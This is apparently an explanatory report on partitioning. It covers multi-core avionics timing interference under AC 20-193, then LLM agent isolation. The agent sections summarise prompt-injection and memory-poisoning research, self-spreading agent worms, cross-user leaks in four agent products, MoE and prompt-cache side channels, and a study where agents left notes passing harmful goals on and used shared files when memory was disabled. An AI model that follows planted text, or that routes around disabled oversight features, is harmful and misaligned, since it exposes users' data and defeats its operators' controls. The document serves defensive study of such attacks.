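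Aircraft makers have little choice about using multi-core chips. Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019) noted in a report for the FAA, *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, that many vendors no longer sell single-core processors. Multi-core chips also use less power and need less cooling. But chip makers design them for a mass market whose buyers care about average speed. They deliberately provide less shared hardware than all the cores could use at once, according to *robust partitioning is dead what now*, a page from Lynx, which sells operating systems and hypervisors.

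This causes delays in memory chips, for example. Each chip consists of banks, and each bank keeps one row of data open. On the Xilinx ZCU102 board, reading from the open row takes 72 memory clock cycles. If another core has just opened a different row in the same bank, the read takes 112 cycles, or 56 percent longer. No configuration table assigns the open row to a partition, because the hardware opens whichever row the latest request needs.

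### What AC 20-193 requires

The main guidance is the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), and EASA's nearly identical *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). They apply when a processor has at least two active cores and either the hardware or at least one application is level A, B or C. They exempt cores that run the same software in lockstep so that the system can compare their outputs, and cores connected only by ordinary avionics data buses.

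Both define an interference channel as a platform property that may cause interference between applications or tasks. A shared cache is one example, and the open row in a memory bank is another. Robust partitioning has two parts. Robust resource partitioning requires that

- no partition can contaminate the storage that holds another's code, data or input and output;
- no partition can consume more than its allocation of shared resources; and
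- a failure of hardware that only one partition uses cannot harm the others.

Robust time partitioning requires that no partition use more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. The platform must achieve this by mitigating interference between cores.

The objectives depend on the highest assurance level on the processor.

| What the applicant must do | Levels A and B | Level C |
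|---|---|---|
| Describe the processor, its software and the plan for sharing resources (two objectives) | Yes | Yes |
| Determine and document the configuration settings | Yes | Yes |
| Identify interference channels and verify the protection against them | Yes | Optional if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning |
| Show that total demand stays within the available resources | Yes | No |
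| Verify that all the software works and finishes in time | Yes | Yes |
| Test the data and control links between software components | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and contain failures inside the processor | Yes | No |
| Summarise how the evidence meets the objectives | Yes | Yes |

A further objective, on accidental changes to critical settings, is now in separate hardware guidance.

The rule on testing has the largest effect on cost. An applicant that has shown that the platform provides both parts of robust partitioning may verify each application and determine its worst-case execution time (WCET) separately, with no software running on the other cores. On any other platform, the applicant may do this only for software whose interference it has mitigated or ruled out by design. It must test the rest on the real processor with all the software running in the final configuration. Adding an application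 like Fuel to such a platform could therefore mean retesting other applications there, an expense that incremental acceptance is supposed to avoid. A level C applicant that skips the interference analysis also loses the right to test separately.

The guidance does not cover two features common in ordinary computers. In dynamic allocation, the operating system moves applications between cores while they run. In simultaneous multithreading, a single physical core runs several threads at once and appears to software as several cores. The FAA says that regulators and industry don't yet know enough about multithreading to write guidance, while EASA says only that the issue is not specific to multi-core processors. EASA adds that anyone who uses these features must still meet the objectives. An applicant may be able to justify switching between allocations that it has verified in advance.

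### Running an application beside stress programs

To measure interference, engineers time an application alone and then time it again beside an interference generator, a program that makes heavy but legal use of one shared resource. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) uses two kinds of generator. One continuously loads a chosen bank of the shared cache, and the other saturates the memory bus and main memory. Each runs in an endless loop on its own core, and hardware counters record how much traffic it produces. The slowdown is

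Δ = *T*(with interference) ÷ *T*(alone).

The study calculates this ratio at many points in each benchmark program to find the regions of code that suffer most.

*Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) describes a fuller procedure. Both authors worked for Rapita Systems, which sells interference generators. The procedure tests one channel at a time and begins with the platform. Engineers run a generator alone on one core, then start copies of it on the other cores. If the first copy slows down or its timing becomes more erratic, the channel exists. VanderLeest and Thompson argue that if nothing changes, real applications will not interfere through that channel either, because they use the resource less than the generators do.

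The engineers then measure how heavily the application uses each resource, and run it alongside interference generators for the resources that matter.

Several things can make the results misleading. The counters that measure resource use are mainly debugging aids, and some count the wrong events or nothing at all, so engineers have to check them first. An application that fits in the shared cache when it runs alone may appear never to use main memory, but another application can push its data out of the cache, forcing it to fetch the data from main memory. Cores can interfere even through their private caches, because when two cores hold copies of the same data and one changes its copy, the hardware has to invalidate the other. The operating system can also hide interference by slowing the generator down or terminating an application that misses its deadline.

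In one customer's project, a single cache generator on an eight-core processor stalled the entire real-time operating system until someone stopped the generator. The fault-injection tests on XtratuM and µC/OS-II could not have revealed this kind of failure, because the generator makes no invalid calls and writes to no forbidden address.

VanderLeest and Thompson treat the longest time measured alongside the interference generators as an upper bound on worst-case execution time, arguing that no real application would cause more interference. The bound is valid only if the generators cause the worst interference the hardware allows and the tests also exercise the application's slowest path. Such generators are difficult to write. Iorga, Sorensen and colleagues used automatic search to tune their "enemy programs" on five chips in *Slow and Steady* (2020), and developed statistical methods to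 make the measurements repeatable.

Engineers who test interference channels separately must then decide how to combine the results. In an example from VanderLeest and Thompson, interference through resource A adds 5 percent to an application's execution time, and interference through resource B adds 7 percent. A margin of 7 percent is enough if the cores reach A and B by independent routes. If both resources are on the same bus, the margin may have to be 12 percent, or more if collisions cause requests to time out.

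The alternative is to calculate a bound from a model of the hardware, as *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) does for shared caches. A calculation can cover cases that the tests didn't produce, but only if the model is accurate. VanderLeest and Thompson consider calculation alone inadequate for real chips, partly because some caches choose pseudo-randomly which data to discard and manufacturers don't disclose every detail of their designs.

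### How large the slowdowns are

Published slowdowns vary widely. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2018) collect six results from earlier research, ranging from 2.98 to 103 times. They also give the worst slowdown for any program in PARSEC, a set of benchmark programs for multi-core processors: 5.5 times with one attacking core, 8.4 with two and 12 with three. VanderLeest and Thompson cite a case in which an attack on a shared structure in the cache slowed a program by a factor of 300.

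These results come from programs designed to do harm, and ordinary neighbours would usually do much less. But a robust partition has to contain a faulty neighbour, and an endless loop that reads memory is a plausible fault. Large slowdowns could also cancel the benefit of using several cores. If an integrator had to allow for a 12-fold slowdown on each of four cores, the four applications would need three times as long as they would running in turn on one core.

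A slowdown measured on one chip is a poor guide to the slowdown on another, and its size depends on both programs involved. *A framework for multi-core schedulability analysis accounting for resource stress and sensitivity* (Davis, Griffin and Bate, 2022) describes each task by how much stress it puts on a shared resource and how sensitive it is to stress from other tasks. A task that mostly does arithmetic might score low on both, while a display task that constantly reads images from memory might score high on both.

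### A missed deadline and a cap on memory traffic

Suppose the invented computer gets a two-core processor. Air Data keeps its 20 ms windows on the first core, and Maintenance now runs at the same time on the second.

When Air Data runs alone, it spends 8 ms calculating and makes 60,000 memory accesses of 100 nanoseconds (ns) each, which take 6 ms. The total of 14 ms leaves 6 ms of its window unused.

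Maintenance then starts searching its log as fast as the memory allows. Up to three of its requests get ahead of each of Air Data's, and each one adds 50 ns. The extra delay is

60,000 × 3 × 50 ns = 9 ms,

so Air Data needs 23 ms. The timer ends its window at 20 ms, before it has calculated the altitude. Maintenance has stayed within its own memory and its own processor time throughout.

The integrator responds by limiting Maintenance to 4,000 memory accesses per millisecond. It can now make at most 80,000 in a 20 ms window. Even if every one of them delays Air Data, the extra time is at most

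80,000 × 50 ns = 4 ms.

| Air Data's time | Alone | Maintenance without a cap | Maintenance with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 8 ms | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Its own memory accesses | 6 ms | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Waiting for Maintenance | 0 ms | 9 ms | up to 4 ms |
| Total | 14 ms | 23 ms | up to 18 ms |

Air Data fits its window again, and will still fit if another program replaces Maintenance, because the limit applies to whatever runs on the second core. But Maintenance made about 7,800 accesses per millisecond before the limit, so its search now takes almost twice as long.

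The result also depends on the 50 ns delay. If an unlucky pattern of accesses to one memory bank raised it to 80 ns, the worst case would be 14 + 6.4 = 20.4 ms, and Air Data would miss its deadline despite the cap.

### What the protections cost

The cap in the example works like MemGuard, a program that uses the processor's counters to track each core's memory traffic. A core that uses up its budget has to wait for the next accounting period. Lynx points out that a long period lets a core make all its requests in one burst, while a short one wastes capacity that cores don't use in time. Regulation also takes processor time, which *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (2026) re-examines. A core can also stay within a cap on its total traffic while sending every request to the one memory bank a neighbouring core needs. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time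 System* (2026) addresses this by regulating each bank separately.

Integrators can use cache colouring to divide a shared cache between partitions. The address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go, so an operating system or hypervisor can give each partition memory whose addresses map to a different part of the cache. Partitions then cannot push out each other's data. Some processors can divide the cache in hardware instead.

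This protection slows partitions even when their neighbours are idle, because each has only a fraction of the cache and memory bandwidth. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems*, measured the effect on a ZCU102 board, which has four Cortex-A53 cores and a 1 MB shared cache. They used the Jailhouse hypervisor with cache colouring and MemGuard, and compared benchmark programs on reduced shares with the same programs using the whole cache and all the bandwidth. The size of the shares could significantly affect a program's execution time. However, the integrator sets this slowdown by choosing the shares and can measure it before flight, unlike the delays that an unknown neighbour might cause.

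Equal shares of cache and bandwidth may waste capacity on programs that don't need it. Sun and colleagues' algorithm jointly assigns tasks, cache and bandwidth to cores. On one set of benchmarks, it found workable arrangements for up to 63 percent more groups of tasks than the best earlier method.

### A timing channel in VxWorks MILS

Timing tests can also reveal weaknesses that remain when partitions take turns. Cotroneo, De Simone and Natella (2021), in *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor*, studied a separation kernel that Wind River sells for security-critical systems. Its partitions run on a fixed schedule like that of ARINC 653. The kernel pads each switch between partitions to a fixed length to keep its duration from revealing anything. The vendor supported this design with arguments and code reviews but had not tested it for timing channels.

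Cotroneo and colleagues wrote two malicious partitions that had no permission to communicate. The first repeatedly called a memory-management service, starting 1 ms before the end of its window, so that the kernel would be busy when it was due to switch partitions. The second recorded the time whenever its window began. If the first could make the second start late, it could send a 1 by causing a delay and a 0 by causing none.

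The 72 experiments covered 36 configurations, each tested with and without the attack. Each experiment lasted 15 minutes and was repeated three times. The configurations differed in padded switch time, processor speed, timer frequency and number of harmless partitions. For each configuration, a statistical test compared the average time between switches with and without the attack.

The attack had a detectable effect only when the processor ran at its highest speed and the switch time was 10 microseconds or less. That speed existed only on an emulated board, which scored about four times as high as the physical board on a speed benchmark. On the physical board, a long enough switch time prevented the channel. The study shows that a change of processor or configuration can open a channel, but not that the original board had one. Its test compared only averages, so it could have missed an attack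 that made the switch times more variable without changing their average.

Longer padding closes the channel, but the processor does no useful work during the padding. The longest switch time in the experiments was 10 ms, a tenth of the 100 ms window that Cotroneo and colleagues used to calibrate the emulator.

A channel between cores can be much faster. Lynx describes an experiment in which Michael Schwarz sent 2,300 bits per second between two cores of an Intel Core i7. The cores shared no memory region, and he used only the delay from open memory rows. That rate is 230 times the 10 bits per second that security engineers often tolerate.

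### No interference or bounded interference

Engineers disagree about whether any multi-core platform can meet the definition of robust partitioning. Lynx argues that this is practically impossible, and attributes the same view to Francisco Cazorla of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Memory and caches can be divided in advance, but most shared parts, such as the open rows in DRAM, go to whichever core requests them first. Limits on how often or how long a partition uses these parts are too imprecise to guarantee each partition its share. One uncontrolled interference channel is enough to break the partitioning, so a platform would have to control all of them. Lynx concludes that a multi-core processor cannot host an arbitrary mix of applications.

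Rapita Systems accepts that interference will remain but reads the definition differently. It considers time partitioning robust if every partition is guaranteed to meet its critical deadlines despite interference. Green Hills Software is more optimistic. It says that an operating system can control the use of shared resources, and that its own product was the first to be part of a multi-core certification. All three companies sell products that fit their positions. Lynx advises customers to choose an operating system with easy access to hardware counters instead of looking for a robustly partitioned one, and Rapita Systems sells the tests that its interpretation requires.

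The research behind Lynx's argument is more moderate. *Dissecting Robust Resource Partitioning, Robust Time Partitioning, and Robust Partitioning in CAST-32A* (Cazorla, Abella and Mezzetti, 2021) examines the same definitions as they appear in CAST-32A, the position paper that preceded AC 20-193. It finds that robust resource partitioning is preferable but realistic only for some resources, and that robust time partitioning is the only choice for many others.

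The two readings correspond to two different equations. Let *T*(*x*, *m*, *n*) be the time an application takes with inputs *x*, messages *m* and neighbours *n*. Freedom from interference means that

*T*(*x*, *m*, *n*) = *T*(*x*, *m*, *n*′)

for every pair of neighbours. Bounded interference requires only that

*T*(*x*, *m*, *n*) ≤ *D* for every *n*,

where *D* is the deadline. With the cap in place, Air Data takes 14 ms alone and up to 18 ms beside a busy neighbour, so it fails the first condition and meets the second. If Display reads the altitude only at 20 ms, it gets the same value either way. The bound is then enough for a safe aircraft, although Air Data itself could still measure the difference and learn something about its neighbour.

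The wording of AC 20-193 supports Rapita Systems on time partitioning, because it refers to mitigating interference, not eliminating it. Lynx has the better case on resource partitioning, because under the definition partitions cannot exceed their allocation of shared resources, with no exception for parts that nobody can allocate.

The practical difference is smaller than Lynx's title suggests. A platform without robust partitioning can still be certified, and an applicant can test an application separately after mitigating the interference that affects that application. The range of neighbouring applications that the timing bound covers matters more. If engineers measured Air Data only beside the current version of Maintenance, any update to Maintenance could make the result invalid. The bound still holds after an update if it comes from an enforced cap, or from tests with generators that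 cause more interference than any real program.

### The 2026 job aid

AC 20-193 states what an applicant must show but not how to show it. In *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with questions for certification reviewers. They work for two British defence organisations, Dstl and QinetiQ, and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. No regulator issued their guidance, which is based on workshops and their experience of certification reviews rather than new measurements.

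Sharp and colleagues arrange the assessor's questions by the four reviews of a typical project, from planning to final approval. At the planning review, for example, an assessor would ask what causes timing interference between cores and how the applicant will find it. They recommend a single interference analysis that engineers start at this stage and update throughout development. They also recommend the analysis for level C systems, where AC 20-193 makes it optional.

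In the dispute over robust partitioning, they are closer to the position of Lynx, whose page they cite. They consider robust time partitioning "far less likely to be achievable" with current hardware features alone, and warn that operating systems and hypervisors that offer it may leave much of the processor's capacity unused. Most applicants will therefore need to profile the processor, add safety margins and test the complete software under stress. They compare AC 20-193 with a stricter draft US military rule, which requires each core that supports a safety-critical function to have its own lowest-level cache and a dedicated share of any higher-level cache.

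Several of their questions concern hardware behaviour that a timing test could easily miss. Some cores get faster access to shared resources than others because of where they sit on the chip, so a result from one core may not apply to another. Some processors slow down when they overheat, without involving any software. A processor's microcode can also change after certification. When manufacturers updated it to block the Spectre attack, which extracts secrets through timing, some processors became significantly slower. A timing result is therefore reliable only for the microcode version on which engineers measured it.

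## Experiments on interference between language-model agents

A partitioning analysis begins by listing everything that applications share. The same method works for agents, whose list has four entries. One entry is tools, including the credentials (passwords and access keys) that agents need to use them.

| Shared resource | What one agent can change for another | Nearest counterpart on an aircraft computer |
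|---|---|---|
| Context window | Any later output, through any text it adds | Memory shared by the processes inside one partition |
| Memory store | The text that the harness later loads into the other's context | A message port with no fixed sender or receiver |
| Tools and credentials | Files, accounts and settings that the other relies on | A shared device |
| Model server | How fast the model responds and, occasionally, what it writes | Processor, cache and memory bus |

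*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by the boundary at which isolation first fails, such as the one between a user and an agent or between two agents. This scheme is better than a list of resources for tracing how a failure spreads, but a list makes it easier to check that nothing is missing.

Some of the experiments study accidents, in which every user is honest, and others study attacks, in which someone plants text to cause harm. The rates from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable, because an attacker can keep trying until some text works.

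### One stream of text

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a request through a typical agent. The harness joins the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, saved memories, the conversation so far and the new request into one text, which it gives to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and calls the model again. After a few rounds, a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) may contain text from the developer, several users and an unknown web page.

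The model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. Suppose that the sequence contains instructions *s*, text *a* from one agent and text *b* from another. To isolate the first agent, the probability *P* of each output *y* that the model produces for it would have to satisfy

*P*(*y* | *s*, *a*, *b*) = *P*(*y* | *s*, *a*, *b*′)

for every *b* and *b*′. Nothing in an ordinary model call enforces this. Training may teach a model to ignore *b* most of the time, but that is a tendency of the model and not a limit on it. A model call has no counterpart to the memory management unit, which blocks forbidden accesses however faulty the program is.

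If the harness only appends text to the context window, one agent cannot overwrite another's words, which satisfies one part of space partitioning. This gives little protection, because a later sentence can still change how the model responds to an earlier one.

Pirch and colleagues report that no widely adopted method yet separates data from instructions inside a model. They compare the problem with Data Execution Prevention, in which an operating system marks regions of memory as data so that the processor will not run them as instructions. A harness can also label a web page as data, but the label is just more text for the model to interpret.

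Two agents in one context window are therefore like two processes in one ARINC 653 partition, unprotected from each other. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests the effect of separating them, using two robots, Alice and Bob. In the default set-up, a single model call receives both robots' observations and chooses actions for both. The experimenters planted text only in Alice's observations and checked whether it affected Bob.

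With the shared call, it did so in all five runs of one phase and in three of five runs when the condition was repeated. The model sometimes gave the planted task to Bob instead of Alice, so the robot that acted was not the one that had observed the text. Separate calls stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner, a task list and a combined memory. Separating the calls did not make either robot resistant to text planted in its own observations. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed occasional spread through the planner or the memory.

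### Carry-over without an attacker

Separate context windows don't isolate agents if the harness fills them from the same memory store. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when honest users share a memory store. In its main example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user, who means the previous calendar year, asks the same question and gets the wrong number.

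Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could complete correctly without it. They ran each task with and without the earlier user's entry in the shared state, three times per pair, and counted how often the entry changed the output. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

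Two of the three test sets used an agent that writes code to query the hospital databases MIMIC-III and eICU. This agent stores past questions with their solutions and retrieves similar ones as examples. The third used an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, where the whole conversation history stays visible across users.

| Type of convention carried over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
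| Meaning of a term | 59% | 89% | 83% |
| Way of transforming data, such as rounding | 69% | 67% | 20% |
| Procedure | 44% | 64% | 67% |
| All types | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| All types, after cleaning the entries | 41% | 33% | 6% |

In one Slack case, a user agreed with the assistant that the main channel was only for official announcements. When a later user asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the assistant chose a smaller one, which halved the survey's reach.

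For the last row of the table, a language model rewrote each entry before the harness saved it, removing personal conventions and keeping the rest. This worked well on conversations, but on the hospital databases it removed a convention from the description of a solution and left it in the stored code, which the agent then copied. A tool might be able to find and delete rounding, which is a single function call, but a procedure can shape the whole program. On MIMIC-III, rewriting reduced the carry-over of procedures only from 44 to 41 percent.

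Most of these failures would be hard for a user to notice because they were wrong answers rather than missing ones. On eICU, 98 percent of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers and 2 percent were missing answers. MIMIC-III has a more complicated structure, so altered code failed to run more often, and 41 percent of its failures produced no answer.

These rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors in related tasks. They measure how often an agent misapplies a conflicting entry, not how often ordinary requests go wrong. They also don't show how often users of a real team's agent leave such entries, which probably varies a great deal between teams.

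It is also debatable whether this is a failure of partitioning. The amended Alternative Gold Standard holds the authorised messages *m* fixed and forbids any other influence. If a team has chosen to share its agent's memory, the entry about "last year" is an authorised message with bad content, which partitioning is not meant to stop. An avionics receiver can check for bad content because engineers specify in advance what each message means and how old it may be. Here the store kept the convention but not the conditions under which it was valid, so the agent had little to check it against. If the team had not meant to share conventions, the same entry would be an unauthorised influence. A designer therefore has to decide which entries may pass between users before anyone can test for unauthorised ones.

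*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports carry-over in all 20 models tested, at rates from 20 to 100 percent. The models came from nine families and had between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Content carried over mainly when it was attached to a name, and without a name the rate fell to zero. Yang and colleagues' rounding rules had no special name and still carried over, so the zero rate may depend on how the experiment introduced its content. Persistence depended more on the type of content than on the model's size. The models corrected false facts that contradicted their training, but preferences and personas persisted.

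A shared store can also disclose one user's data to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with invented users in which such disclosures came from a search over all users' entries. Dividing the store by user blocked this path, as did checking each entry's owner, either before or after the search. These checks resemble the port-ownership check that Zhao and colleagues found missing from ARINC 653, and ordinary code can perform them without relying on the model's judgement.

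### Planted entries and text that spreads

An attacker can use the same stores deliberately. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) divides such an attack into two stages. First, harmful text enters a conversation, a memory store or a skill (a saved description of how to do a task). The text then has no effect until a later, unrelated request activates it. Some leading agents resisted attacks within a single interaction but were vulnerable to delayed ones, so a test that stops after one interaction can miss the vulnerability. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) provides a benchmark for attacks whose effects outlast the attacker's access.

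Text can change form between the two stages because agents often summarise old conversations to save space. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) examines harmful content that survives summarising, an effect it calls memory laundering. A filter that looks for the original wording could miss the content in the summary. The receiving agent may also have no sign that the summary came from an untrusted source.

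Planted text becomes more dangerous if it causes an agent to copy it to a place where other agents will read it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies this in agents that keep their state in files. The text spreads through the agents' normal way of reading instructions, so an attacker doesn't have to break into any program. An agent with few permissions can influence one with more if the second treats the first one's output as guidance. The text may also take effect long after it was written, for example when an agent reads it after a restart.

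Reading can therefore compromise an agent's own behaviour, because its model may act on whatever it reads. Avionics space partitioning, by contrast, has no rule against reads. The worm study exempts reads by ordinary programs that never pass the text to a model. A backup tool can safely copy a contaminated file.

Planted text can spread between agents that have no shared memory or direct connection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant works for a different person, has its own private memory and cannot contact the others. For text planted in a document to spread, one assistant must retain it in memory and reproduce it in a new document, which another person's assistant must then read and store. Separate memories do not block this path, because people share documents on purpose. In avionics terms, the documents are an authorised channel, so the receiving agent would have to defend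 itself.

The memory survey gives two more examples. In a 2024 simulation with up to a million agents, harmful content spread through conversations between randomly paired agents. In a 2026 study, experimenters gave agents harmful goals, and the agents left notes to get later agents to pursue the same goals. When the experimenters switched off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead, which is equivalent to an unlisted path in a partitioning analysis.

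### Tools and isolation in four products

Agents that share tools can interfere with each other without exchanging text, because tools connect them to files, accounts and other programs. One agent might change a setting that another depends on, or replace a program that the other will later run. If a memory store holds login details, an agent might also use one person's account while working for another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies how recording each credential's owner affects this misuse. Jing and colleagues add that a tool can influence an agent before anyone runs it, because the model reads the tool's description when choosing between tools.

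Pirch and colleagues tested how well four existing products control these paths. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source assistant that works with its user's files, email and calendar. The other three are related products. IronClaw is designed primarily for security, Nanobot has a small codebase, and NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. None of the four had an equivalent of process isolation, the operating-system mechanism that gives each running program its own memory. Results from successive tool calls went into the same context, where one tool's output could affect how the agent used the next.

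The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each product. Some came from another person who was allowed to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill. Before every attempt they restored the machine to the same saved state. A monitor in the machine's operating system recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on the agent's account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

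| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| On protected files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Through tools, messages and logs | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The totals differ because some attacks did not apply to some products. IronClaw lacked features that four of the attacks needed, which partly explains its low count.

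In the first two rows, the three products that the researchers tested with a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) blocked 13 of the 15 attacks on protected files, settings and secrets, but 11 of the 13 attacks across users, skills and memory succeeded. The fourth product, OpenClaw, does not use a sandbox by default. Established methods can protect the computer from the agent, but these products did little to protect one user of the agent from another. In all four, one user could obtain data from another user's session. All four would also send messages to outsiders, although they are designed only to reply.

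The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most still worked after some rewording. With GPT-5.5, the attack on another user's data did not succeed within the budget they set. A better model may therefore make a leak harder to cause, but the product itself still did not prevent it. The tests used recommended settings in May 2026, when the products were only months old, so later versions may do better.

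### Requests that share a batch

Agents with separate contexts, stores and tools may still use the same model server. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch. In principle each request is a separate calculation. At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

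The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example,

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010,

because 1004 rounds to 1000 and 1008 rounds to 1010. The routines that run a model split long sums in different ways for different batch sizes, since the fastest method for one request is not the fastest for a hundred. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

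The server is deterministic in that exactly the same set of requests gives the same results, but a single user does not control the other requests. In the notation of the Alternative Gold Standard, *B*(*x*, *n*) changes with *n*, even though no text passes between requests.

Thinking Machines removed the effect by rewriting the routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. As with cache partitioning on a multi-core processor, isolation slows a user's work even when nobody else is sharing the hardware. Engineers have come closer to the avionics standard here than with any other shared resource in agent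 systems, although the fix isolates only the model's output, not its response time.

A reworded answer about Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but a switch from refusing a dangerous request to answering it would not be. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such switches by running the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. In tests of three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 percent of the safety-related answers changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had mistaken for a different decision. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, or one answer in 600. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent and was highest in models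 whose wording also changed most with batch size.

A further test kept the batch size at eight and varied the content of the neighbouring requests. It found no overall effect, but it could have detected only a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first test. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1 percent of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 times a model switched between refusing and complying, or made a similar switch, 28 were in the unsafe direction. This imbalance is a reason to repeat the test with more data, since the result does not establish that neighbours' content is harmless.

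The batch-invariant routines prevented score changes here too. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed earlier, and 22 scores changed again with the standard software but none with the batch-invariant version. This supports rounding as the cause, at least for three small models on one type of server.

### Experts with limited room

Some model designs create a stronger link between requests. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them to save computation. Some versions limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and two requests each contain two tokens that would be routed to it. If the server assigns the first request's tokens first, the second request's tokens must skip that expert or go to a less suitable one. The second request's answer then depends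 on the first request's content.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this on Mixtral, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer that sends each token to two of them. Their batch had eight requests of 12 tokens each, so an expert received on average

2 × 96 ÷ 8 = 24 tokens.

They set the limit at 38. Their choice of the other seven requests changed the model's most probable answer to "1 + 1" from 2 to 1.

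The conditions favoured the attack. It failed with no limit, which is Mixtral's normal setting, with a limit of 48 tokens or more, and when the target request came first in the batch. The model also only slightly preferred its original answer, giving "2" a probability of 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about services in use, but it shows that a server can let one customer's text alter another's answer even when the two never share a context window. Batch-invariant arithmetic would not prevent this, because the dependence comes from the model's design rather than from rounding errors.

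*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines a threat to secrecy in a related design, where each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so requests compete for places. An attacker may learn about another user's text from its effect on the attacker's own results. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that the choice of experts can also leak information through the hardware. The active experts depend closely on the input and leave traces in shared components, from which an attacker can infer parts of a user's text.

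### Prompt caches shared between customers

Servers also save intermediate results, so if a new prompt (the text a user sends) begins with the same words as a recent one, the server can reuse the earlier calculation and respond sooner. This resembles the processor cache in Krodel's example, where one partition's timing depended on what another had left in the cache. The prompt cache also reveals information, because an unusually fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

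Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have sent the same text. A second account then sent a prompt that was identical for the first 95 percent. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using a statistical threshold strict enough to make a false alarm extremely unlikely.

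The audit detected caching at eight of the services, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models, it found sharing only within an organisation, which matched the companies' documentation and suggests that the method works. However, the method can miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported reusing earlier results, but its response times showed no detectable difference. The negative results for the other nine services are therefore less reliable than the positive results for the eight.

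The practical danger in these tests was limited. An observer could check a guess about what another customer had sent, with moderately good accuracy for long prompts. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece, because they could not reliably detect a single additional matching token, and each guess added its own text to the cache. After the researchers warned them, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, so the figures apply to the services as they were in late 2024. Giving every user a separate cache would prevent this leak between users and keep much of the saving from caching, since different people rarely send prompts with the same long beginning.

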